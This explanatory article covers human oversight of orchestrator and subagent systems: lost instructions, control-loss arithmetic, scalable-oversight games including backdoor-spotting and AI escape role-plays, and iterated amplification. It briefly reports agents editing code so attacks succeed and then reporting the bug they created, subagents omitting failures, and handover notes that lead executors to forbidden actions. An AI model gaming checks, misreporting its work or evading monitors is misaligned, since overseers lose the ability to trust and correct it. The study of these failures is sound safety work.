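# Human oversight of AI agents that delegate to other agents

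## How an AI agent hands work to other agents, and what overseeing it requires

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide the loop into three repeating steps, in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools and observes the outcome. One of those tools may start another agent, so the first agent need not do all the work itself. An agent that splits a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results is an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are its subagents. Subagents can start subagents of their own. The delegation chain is the series of handovers from the person who set the task to the agent that finally acts.

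Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other firms for a study funded by Australia's industry department. They found in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately built systems of connected agents. The exception was coding, where commercial products already started worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, so much of the evidence about delegation comes from software development.

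### One task, down the chain and back

For example, a developer who is about to release a web shop asks a coding agent to look for vulnerabilities in the shop's code. Earlier in the conversation, she mentioned that the test server holds real customer records, so nobody should try an attack on it.

The agent becomes an orchestrator. It divides the code into five areas (login, payments, file uploads, admin pages and outside libraries) and starts a reviewer for each. The upload reviewer reads its files, marks five suspicious places and starts a verifier for each. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for the company's coding agent Claude Code, gives this pattern as its example of nested delegation. One verifier must establish whether an attacker could write a file outside the upload folder, and it splits the job among three more agents. One traces where the file name comes from,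 another builds the program, and the third tries the attack.

The agents at the bottom then report back in a few sentences each. The verifier turns these reports into a verdict with a short reason, the reviewer summarizes five verdicts in a paragraph or two, and the orchestrator summarizes the work of five reviewers in one page for the developer.

Security reviews in practice have much the same parts, though usually in fewer layers. Trail of Bits, a security firm, has a workflow with 4 to 14 reviewers, each responsible for one stretch of the code, and about 8 to 10 agents in all on a mid-size target. The internet company Cloudflare assigns one "hunter" agent to each class of attack. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains that a hunter that finds interesting code outside its assignment starts a sibling agent to pursue it. About 9% of the tasks across the company's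 code arise this way, without a person having planned them.

### Why agents delegate

The main reason is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. A review of a large codebase overfills it. When Cloudflare's engineers first ran their review as a single session, the window filled up after about an hour and the model lost track of bugs it had already found. They now keep each agent below a quarter of its window. Performance can suffer well before the window is full. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, uses the term "context rot" for the decline that sets in as less relevant material accumulates. When subagents do the reading, the orchestrator is left with the requirements and the conclusions.

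Delegation also saves time, because agents can work on independent parts in parallel and finish when the slowest part is done. It also allows each agent to have specialised instructions and tools. A reviewer that has tools for reading files but none for changing them cannot damage the code, which improves safety. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends using a separate agent to check work because it does not inherit the assumptions of the conversation that produced the work. The guide also notes that each subagent adds "a layer of indirection" between the developer and what is happening.

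That drawback is hard to separate from the benefit, because anything a subagent keeps out of the orchestrator's context also stays out of the conversation the developer is reading.

### What each handover drops

A subagent gets a written task rather than the parent agent's conversation. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts with its own instructions, the parent agent's message and, in most cases, the project's standing instruction files. It does not see the earlier conversation or the files the parent has read. A "fork" is the exception, because it copies the whole conversation. So the developer's remark about the test server reaches a reviewer only if the orchestrator writes it into the task, and it reaches the agent that tries the attack only if the reviewer and the verifier each write it into the next task. If the developer had put the warning in a standing instruction file, most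 subagents would have loaded it directly, but few people know in advance which of their remarks they will need to put there.

A subagent sends its parent a report rather than the transcript, which is the full record of what the subagent read, wrote and did. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, the parent may summarise that report again in its own answer. The transcript is kept in a separate file, but a report that omits a problem gives no one a reason to open it.

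*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured how these losses affect accuracy. Four models looked up simple facts: publication years of books, ages of Nobel laureates, growth rates of economies, and launch years of products. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator without web access had to pass each question to a subagent that could search, and saw only the subagent's final answer. For facts older than the models' training data, both arrangements had an accuracy of 0.77. For newer facts, the single agent scored 0.75 and the delegating arrangement 0.66. When the orchestrator could choose whether to delegate, the score was 0.64.

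The transcripts show where the errors occurred. One orchestrator was asked about the book *The Calamity Club* but sent its subagent to look for a film of that name. In another run, a website blocked a subagent, the subagent did not mention this in its answer, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. A third orchestrator received a publication year of 2016 and replaced it with 2022 from memory. Telling subagents to report their failures helped only a little.

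These models were more than a year old when the study came out, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to newer systems. The orchestrator also had no search tool, whereas most coding agents can open a file and check. The kinds of loss are harder to dismiss, because they occurred across a single layer and on questions with one-line answers. A security finding has many more details to lose. Models of hierarchy call the share of the original intention lost at each layer "control loss".

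### How fast the tree grows

Two numbers fix the size of the tree. Depth is the number of layers of subagents below the agent that the person talks to. Fan-out is the number of subagents that one agent starts. If every agent above the bottom layer starts *b* subagents and the depth is *d*, the total is

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ = *b*(*b*ᵈ − 1)/(*b* − 1), for *b* greater than 1.

If the security review splits in five at each of three levels, it uses 5 reviewers, 25 verifiers and 125 agents below the verifiers, for a total of 155 subagents.

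| Fan-out | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 155 | 780 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 11,110 |

Real trees are irregular, and products cap them (Claude Code allows three layers by default), so the table gives an upper bound for each pair of numbers. Of the 155 subagents, the 125 in the bottom layer are the ones that build programs and try attacks. The agents write 155 tasks and 155 reports in total, while the developer who wrote the one original request reads a single page.

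A flatter tree would create a different problem. If the orchestrator started all 155 subagents itself, each would be only one handover away, but all 155 reports would go into one context window, which delegation was meant to avoid. Agents in the intermediate layers leave things out to make the reports short enough to read.

### Seeing, stopping and answering

To stay in charge of such a tree of agents, a person needs oversight, which means being able to see what the agents did and to stop or correct them in time. The person also needs accountability, which means being able to establish who is responsible for the result.

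How well a person can oversee agents depends partly on how much the agents write to each other. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test in which researchers gave Magentic-One, a system of five agents, a quiz question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer it. At the same rate per agent, the security review would produce about 225,000 words, and reviewing code is a much longer job than answering a quiz question. Oversight also depends on how many handoffs separate the overseer from the agent doing the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from early 2026, considers a chain in which agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C. A may have no way to monitor C, so under the framework A checks how well B monitors C instead. This is a sensible fallback, but A's knowledge of C then depends on B.

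A person can stop an agent in time only if they can see what it is doing. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argue that effective intervention requires enough knowledge of the system, a view of its actions and some control over them. They observed that builders tend to supply controls, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglect the other two. If a bottom-layer agent attacks the test server, the developer with a stop button may not receive any report until the attack is over, and she may see nothing on her screen before then that would prompt her to press it.

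Somebody then has to answer for the damage. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes roles that one person holds when using a single agent. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The delegator is whoever assigned the task. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. In the review, the principal is always the developer or her employer, but the delegator of the agent that attacked the server is a verifier, a program that may have stopped running by the time anyone investigates. The owner may be another company altogether. So one party may have the power to withdraw an agent's authority and another the power to switch it off. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for every agent, as a manager does for staff, and note that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent. They add that investigators may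 have to reconstruct the chain of delegation, depending on how the system keeps its logs.

### Approving actions, monitoring transcripts, checking results

The term "human in the loop" covers several different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a plan, one who watches a stream of activity, and one who inspects the final product each see different information.

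Approving each action is the earliest check and the only one that can prevent a harmful act outright. The agent stops, shows the command it is about to run, and waits. But when a task needs dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The sample was not representative, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it does show that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review actions carefully. Deep delegation also makes the decision harder, since a prompt may come from an agent whose task the developer has never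 read. Approving a plan at the outset spares her the interruptions. It would not help with the test server, because "confirm each finding with a test" is a good plan and the mistake is an address inside one command.

Monitoring transcripts, during the work or afterwards, can reveal how an agent reached its result, but people seem readiest to give up this job. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners reported letting the agent run with little active monitoring, and one interviewee said that following too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". This is understandable, since people delegate to avoid doing the work. But anyone who skips the transcript has to rely on the agent's own report, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) warns may be inaccurate.

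Checking the finished result takes the least effort and scales best, and it is a strong check for some kinds of results. Cloudflare found that its agents would edit the source code to make an attack work and then report the bug they had created. It now requires every confirmed finding to come with a test that runs against the unmodified code. Ordinary software checks that the files cited in the finding exist, a separate agent tries to disprove the finding, and a person reviews every fix before it is added to the code.

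An agent can reach a correct result by a bad procedure. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare the walking speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer passed, and the team noticed the problem only when they looked at how the agent had worked. Wu and colleagues note that an agent can also do harm that leaves no trace in the finished code, such as running a command that deletes data or exposing secrets when it reads a file. Similarly, the developer could test every finding on her page without learning that an agent had attacked the server.

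She also cannot test findings that are missing from a report. If the payments reviewer skipped half its files and reported no problems, its report would look just like that of a reviewer that read everything. Cloudflare gives no figure for the bugs it misses, because nobody has a full list of the bugs in a codebase and repeat runs keep finding new ones. An organisation can check coverage, although a complete record of coverage doesn't show how carefully an agent looked. Trail of Bits makes each reviewer fill in a ledger row for every unit of code and every question about it. In a security-review example from OpenAI, ordinary software stops the run unless agents have reviewed every candidate finding exactly once.

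## How much control survives each layer of delegation

The developer's warning about the test server can be lost at any of three handovers before it reaches the agent that tries the attack. Companies have a similar problem. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Williamson (1967) argued that firms cannot grow without limit, because a manager's intentions are gradually lost on their way down the hierarchy.

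### Williamson's model of the firm

The model uses three quantities. The span of control, *s*, is the number of subordinates each manager has, which corresponds to fan-out in a tree of agents. The number of levels, *n*, includes both the top manager and the production workers, so there are *n* − 1 handovers. The fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out is *a*, so control loss at each layer is 1 − *a*.

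Williamson took his picture of the loss from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people copy a drawing in turn, each from the copy before. After eighteen copies an owl had become a recognisable cat. Williamson also assumed that nobody further down restores what an earlier handover has garbled. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, give an example: if one handover keeps 90% and the next keeps 95% of what it receives, 85.5% is left. With the same fraction at every handover, the share that reaches the bottom is

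*A* = *a*ⁿ⁻¹.

When *a* is 0.95, about 77% of the original intention remains after five handovers, and when *a* is 0.90, about 59% remains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of AI agents. It assumes a loss of 3% per handover, which leaves about 86% of the intention after five handovers and 74% after ten.

Compounding alone doesn't produce a best number of levels. That comes from setting the loss against the payroll. Each new level multiplies the number of workers by *s*, but it multiplies useful output by only *as*. Williamson's net revenue is

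(*P* − *r*)(*as*)ⁿ⁻¹ − *w*₀*s*ⁿ/(*s* − *β*),

where *P* is the price of a unit of output, *r* its cost apart from wages, *w*₀ a production worker's wage, and *β* the factor by which pay rises from one level to the next. In a profitable small firm the first term starts out ahead and growth pays. The second term grows at the faster rate, though, and eventually catches up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

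*n* = 1 + ln[ *w*₀/(*P* − *r*) · *s*/(*s* − *β*) · ln *s*/ln(*as*) ] / ln *a*.

The same arithmetic applies to a tree of agents. Suppose each agent above the bottom layer delegates to five others, each handover preserves 0.8 of the control, and running any agent costs 0.4 of what a bottom-layer agent would be worth if it did exactly what the developer wanted.

| Depth | Value of the work | Cost of all agents | Net |
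|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 64 | 62.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 256 | 312.4 | −56.4 |

The best depth here is two. If each handover keeps 0.9 instead, the best depth is six, so the answer depends heavily on a number that nobody running such a tree is likely to know.

Economists have disputed the limit. Calvo and Wellisz argued that it disappears if employees cannot tell when someone is checking them, and Marris and Mueller argued that effective monitoring can correct errors on the way down. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments, the second on the grounds that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. That is true of Bartlett's copyists, who saw only the previous drawing. But an agent that can open the original request, or a subagent that loads the project's standing instructions directly, is in a better position. Williamson's model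 therefore fits best where each agent sees only its parent's message.

A "fraction of intention" is also an awkward measure, because the warning about the test server either arrives or it doesn't, and 95% of a task description could be everything except that warning. Suppose the developer has ten requirements and each has a 95% chance of surviving a handover, independently of the others. Each requirement then has an 86% chance of surviving three handovers, but the chance that all ten survive is only 21%.

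Control also depends on information passed back up the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a boss whose orders depend on a worker's reports, which in turn depend on how well the boss asked. In eight of ten runs, control held for a while and then collapsed permanently. But the collapses appeared only after they changed the model so that poor requests damaged the answers more than proportionally. The simulation shows how an orchestrator could lose control over a long job, but it provides little evidence of how often that would happen.

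### How many agents one person can supervise

A person who supervises agents can regain some control by checking on them, as a manager does with subordinates. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can manage this way. They call this number "fan-out", which here means the machines under a person rather than the subagents under an agent.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with neglect time, *N*, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *I*, is how long the person then needs to put it back on course. One robot takes up *I*/(*N* + *I*) of the person's time, so the largest number that one person can serve is

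(*N* + *I*)/*I* = *N*/*I* + 1.

If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one developer can oversee at most 11 such agents, because the developer can attend to ten others while the first one works.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, present this figure as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to all the others. By that test, one agent that can be left for only 10 minutes would reduce the team from 11 to four. They also note that a person needs time to regain context after switching. If that took two minutes per visit, the interaction time would rise to five minutes and the upper bound would fall from 11 to seven.

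It is less clear whether people reach even the corrected figure. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its supervisor believes it can. In their study, the two most common versions of the formula overestimated how many robots people handled. In their model, performance falls further below the bound as belief and ability diverge. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found instead that maximum team sizes always equaled or exceeded the formula's figure. But those results came from mathematics and simulation, and they varied with how the person's attention was scheduled. Perkins and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to what a developer with a dozen windows open can manage.

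Developers who run several coding agents at once mostly stay well below 11. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at one research organisation. Eight typically ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. In a separate test with 16 developers, a dashboard and planning tool helped people finish 63% more tickets per unit of time and supervise about one more agent at peak. The tool did not significantly improve their sense of control or how successful they felt at redirecting an agent.

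The formula carries over poorly from robots to agents because a developer can check little of an agent's work in 3 minutes. She can see that a robot is stuck behind a tree, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working and reporting normally, so she has to read some of its output to find out. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens (fragments of words) per second, while an adult reads about 5. At those rates, she can read less than 2% of 30 minutes of continuous output in 3 minutes. Reading all of it would take her more than three hours, and under the formula she could then oversee only one agent.

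She could instead read a few transcripts in full. The security review produces 155, and if she picks 10 at random, the chance that they include a particular bad transcript is about 6%. For a 95% chance she would have to read 148. Common faults are much easier to find. If 15 of the transcripts are bad, a sample of 10 includes at least one of them 65% of the time. A small random sample is therefore a reasonable way to learn what the reviewers generally do wrong, but it would probably miss the one agent that attacked the test server. Searching all the transcripts for the server's address would be a much better way to find that agent, provided she already knows what to look for.

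Even if the developer opens the right transcript, she may miss the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. If the developer recognises a bad transcript half the time, her 6% becomes 3%.

### When extra layers of oversight help

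Other AI systems can read much faster than a person can, but if they do the overseeing, someone has to oversee them. In several proposals for controlling very capable AI, a trusted weak system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often such a sequence would succeed.

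They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat oversight. Both have Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. A Guard rated *E*_G beats a Houdini rated *E*_H with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals Houdini's, and a 9% chance when Houdini is 400 points ahead. Engels and colleagues also give each model a general rating, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assume that a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with its general rating, and levels off once more ability no longer helps.

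Researchers had language models play four games, then used lines fitted to the results to estimate how successful oversight would be when the overseen system is 400 general points above the first overseer.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to find a hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
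| Backdoor Code | Spot a malfunction hidden in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of all debates, so the figure for Debate is much weaker than it looks. All four estimates assume the best number of steps.

To see where that number comes from, take the simplest case, in which a general rating point is worth the same to both players. Let *D* be the whole gap in general ability, *n* the number of steps and *c* the head start that a Guard has over a Houdini of equal general ability. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is

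[1/(1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *c*)/400))]ⁿ.

For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Guard has a 400-point head start | No head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23% | less than 0.01% |

Oversight is most likely to succeed with four steps between the overseer and the most capable agent if the overseer starts with an advantage. Beyond four, the extra chances to fail outweigh the gain from smaller steps. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if the overseer has no such advantage. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose with the capability gap. In Backdoor Code, it rose to two and then fell back to one as the gap widened, because stronger models improved more at planting faults than at finding them.

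Adding a layer has different effects in the two models. In Williamson's firm, it adds a handover that loses the same fraction as every other handover. In nested oversight, it narrows the gap that each overseer has to bridge, so a larger fraction survives each step. If that fraction rises enough, the fraction that survives all the steps rises too. A firm can get some of the same benefit by giving each manager fewer subordinates and more time for each, but it then needs more levels.

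If every agent in the security review runs on the same model, there is no gap in ability for an extra layer to narrow. Adding layers could still raise *a* if smaller tasks are easier to state completely and to check. Otherwise each added layer reduces control, as in Williamson's model of the firm. The percentages in Engels and colleagues' study are best treated as illustrations, because the study tested only single steps and multiplied the results, instructed the models to be deceptive, and used models from early 2025 or before.

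### What survives when models rewrite each other's messages

None of these calculations supplies a value for *a*. Experiments with chains of language models come closer.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver fined because slabs had fallen off his vehicle. After 100 rounds through Thai, it had become a story about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. The loss depended strongly on the language used. On news articles, one model's factual accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.004 per round through French and 0.018 through Thai. Stricter instructions slowed the decline. With almost no randomness in the model's output, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. However, the models had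 only seven to nine billion parameters, and agents rarely translate tasks into Thai when delegating them.

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) ran a test closer to delegation. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as who was responsible for a job, when it was due and what was forbidden. A model rewrote the brief, another call rewrote that version without seeing the original, and so on for six handovers. Zeng compared five formats, from free prose to fixed database-like fields. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. Plain prose lost none when the model was also told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61% to 82% of the facts.

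That is a much better record than Bartlett's copyists had, but an orchestrator also selects from a request, reorders it and adapts it to a plan. Zeng contrasts the relay results with an earlier study of delegation in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and attributes such large drops to stages that transform the content.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a prohibition changes as one agent passes it to another. In each test, a reviewer correctly identified a reason to block an action, such as a missing approval to share a document. A model then wrote a handover note, and an executor that could not see the full policy chose what to do. When the note carried the restriction over directly, it survived every time. When the note simulated compression over several handovers, the restriction lost its force in 97.2% of cases, and the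 executor chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. Notes that left the unresolved approval to the next agent weakened the restriction less often, in 76.7% of cases, but led to forbidden actions in 60.8%. Often the note still mentioned the approval but called it a formality.

These rates are better evidence of how restrictions fail than of how often they fail in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues designed the notes to apply pressure, the several handovers took place inside a single model response, and the executor was told to proceed despite mere caveats. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used plainer conditions, in which an orchestrator passed requirements to two workers and to an agent that merged their proposals. With structured messages and no interference, two mid-sized models adopted a decision that broke a requirement in 2.8% and 8.3% of runs.

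Sun and colleagues repaired 64 damaged notes by restoring the word "stop", the condition to be met, the person who could meet it, and a safe alternative. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the executor to check its authorisation instead reduced them to 1.6%, but it left the notes damaged, so any later agent that relied on them without that instruction would face the same risk.

Reports also lose information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) replaced each agent's experience of an artificial world with the agent's own short account of it. All six models did worse after the handover, and a chain of eight agents got only as far as a single agent had after about four lives in that world. Notes of the same kind recovered most of the loss when they were written by an agent that could read the full record. This is a reason to keep transcripts where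 other agents can read them, even if no person ever reads them.

The developer's warning could have lost its effect even if one agent had done all the work. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports, from 4,416 trials, that as a conversation gets longer, agents become less likely to follow instructions not to do something but keep following instructions to do something.

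### When agents share the same weaknesses

Zeng's results contradict the assumption behind multiplying one fraction by itself, which is that every handover carries the same, independent chance of losing a fact. In one format, the strong model kept about 97.3% of the facts after one handover and the same share after six, where multiplication predicts 85%. The small model, writing in fixed fields, kept 80% after one handover and about 75% after six, where multiplication predicts 26%.

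The likely explanation is that some facts are easy to pass on and others are not. Suppose 95% of instructions always survive and 5% never do. The first handover loses 5% and the next four lose nothing, so 95% remain, rather than the 77% expected from applying the average survival rate five times (0.95⁵). If the chance of survival, *p*, varies between instructions but stays the same at each handover, this calculation never overestimates survival, because the average of *p*ᵏ over *k* handovers is at least the average *p* raised to the power *k*.

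So a deep chain of similar agents can preserve more than Williamson's formula suggests. That may not help the developer much, because a passing remark about what not to touch seems likely to be among the 5%. Mistakes also last as well as facts do. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway down the small model's chains, the wrong name was still there three handovers later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format.

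Shared weaknesses make one agent less reliable as a check on another. Suppose two agents each go wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both get a case right 81% of the time and both get it wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, both probabilities rise by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 4.5 percentage points. A chain that needs both agents to be right then succeeds more often, 85.5% of the time. But if one agent checks the other's work, errors that neither notices get through in 5.5% of cases, more than five times as many as before. Voting among copies of a model has the same weakness. Shared errors are easier for a person to find by random sampling, since a fault common to all 125 bottom-layer agents would appear in almost any ten transcripts.

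Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes another way errors can coincide. An agent that works for approval checks its output against what the layer above is likely to accept, and when that layer does the same, the error grows without anyone noticing. Lumbroso's remedy is to record reasons in a form that an outsider can test, so that nobody has to trust every intermediary. Most of the supporting cases are Lumbroso's own projects, but the argument doesn't depend on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that at least one point in every chain check against an independent source.

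Ordinary software can be such a source. Chen and colleagues had the orchestrator turn each request into a list of requirements that a program could test. On the same runs, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, compared with 59.0% for a language model acting as checker. When the experimenters replaced the orchestrator's list with a correct one, no unsafe decision got through, so the remaining errors had come from how the orchestrator wrote down the user's wishes. For the security review, a program that blocks every command aimed at the test server would work at any depth of delegation, as long as somebody had put the server on its list.

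## The iterated amplification proposal

A program can block the test server's address because somebody could write that rule down beforehand, but most of what a person wants from a piece of work is harder to write down as rules. One proposal for preserving it through many levels of delegation is to use the person's own judgement, or a trained imitation of it, at every node of the tree. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed this idea from 2016 onwards and called it iterated amplification. It predates today's coding agents, and it is a way of training a model, whereas an orchestrator is a way of using one.

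### The loop, step by step

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses the problem of training models on tasks that are too complex for a person to judge. Training requires a way to tell good output from bad. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label photographs, but neither can score advice on economic policy or the defence of a large computer network, because no one person can take in enough of the material. Developers then tend to train on a measurable substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a model that maximises this may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Ajeya Cotra notes in her summary of the proposal, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, that training a model only to imitate a person avoids much of that risk but limits the model to roughly what a person can do.

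Christiano proposes to overcome the limit by giving the person helpers and having the model imitate the whole team. The 2018 paper's example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system.

1. The person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs less, which is more useful and what could go wrong with each, and sends each of them to a copy of the current model.
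2. The person reads the copies' answers, decides how to weigh them (how much extra cost a shorter wait is worth, for instance) and writes a final answer.
3. Developers train the model to produce that final answer directly from the original question.
4. The person starts again with copies of the improved model, which can now help with harder questions.

Amplification is the work of the person and the copies together, and distillation is the training that compresses it into one model. If *H* is the person and *X*ₙ the model after *n* rounds, then

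*X*ₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(*H*, *X*ₙ)).

The model at first answers at random, so the person ignores it and answers the questions that are easy enough to do alone. Once the model has learned those answers, the person can split slightly harder questions into parts that the model can handle.

If training were perfect and every question had five parts, the model would do the work of one person after the first round, six after the second, 31 after the third and 156 after the fourth. The security review also has 156 agents (an orchestrator and 155 subagents), and it needs all of them for every job. The trained model would answer in one step, and its developers would never have to run more than one layer of delegation at a time.

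The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. Its network suggested moves, a search used those suggestions to look further ahead, and the network learned to predict what the search would choose. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and amplification has no such outside score. The only standard is how the person splits questions and combines answers, so a model whose teacher weighs downsides badly will learn to do the same.

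Training takes far more answers than one person could help write, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model on records of the person's decisions and use it in the person's place in most runs. The person keeps supplying new records because the answers to be combined change as the first model improves. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also defines amplification in terms of a human with access to a model, but says an actual human does not have to take part every time.

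### HCH, a tree of people consulting themselves

Christiano's post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016) describes the ideal that this loop approximates. HCH stands for the post's title, so the abbreviation contains itself. In the post's example, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as his best precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment".

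The definition gives an answer only if the copies do some work, because if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends. Vaniver, a commenter, described a strategy that does end. A Hugh who has to prove a theorem works out that three smaller results would be enough and asks a copy to prove each one. Those copies split their problems in the same way until the pieces are easy. Copies on different branches can't see one another's work, so they may prove the same small result thousands of times.

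Another commenter pointed out that a bad set of answers could also satisfy the definition, such as one containing a message that persuades every Hugh who reads it to repeat it. Christiano agreed that several solutions exist when questions can lead back to themselves, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

The same commenter asked what the tree could achieve with ten levels if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also point one another to stored material, but said most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who together do about three million years of work.

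Nobody can build HCH itself. A real version would use a model's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting the model, and it could be no more capable than that model. Christiano didn't know whether it would even be as capable. He also thought that, as with most forms of oversight, a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to serve that person's interests.

### The inductive argument for safety

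Here, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. If the current model is aligned, a person working with several copies of it should also form an aligned system, and a new model that faithfully imitates that system should be aligned too. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the model could become far more capable than the person while remaining aligned.

Cotra sets out three premises that she regards as necessary, but probably not sufficient, for this to work. First, people must be able to decompose hard questions into smaller ones whose answers they can combine. In her strong version of this premise, a person above some threshold of general ability, with similarly intelligent assistants and unlimited time and memory, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. If that is false, the model may stay safe but will stop improving.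 Second, the person must be able to combine aligned copies without creating a system that pursues a goal none of the copies has. Third, training must pass on everything that matters in the person's behaviour without adding new aims.

The 2020 overview describes a version that adds a safeguard for the training premise. The person and the copies also inspect the model whenever training has changed it, so the overseer is always somewhat more capable than the model it oversees.

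Each round is meant to pass on an attitude that Christiano calls corrigibility, which is roughly helping the user while leaving the user in control. Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the proposal, asked about an AI that is supposed to make money and hacks into a bank undetected, unaware that its user would think this wrong. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it had avoided detection because it knew the user would otherwise correct it.

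By this standard, an agent that attacks the developer's test server because the warning never reached it is still aligned. So if the induction is sound, it would give her some assurance that the agent wasn't hiding what it had done, but it would not protect the customer records.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano also expected that some copies would act badly and that their failures would compound from round to round. In October 2016 he proposed a second procedure, reliability amplification, to run alongside the first.

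Three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for all the proposals it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy has a 1% chance of acting badly, two or more of the three are bad in only 0.03% of cases, and exactly one is bad in about 3%. Choosing a proposal at random would bring the failure rate back to 1%, so the procedure helps only if the good copies recognise good proposals more often than chance.

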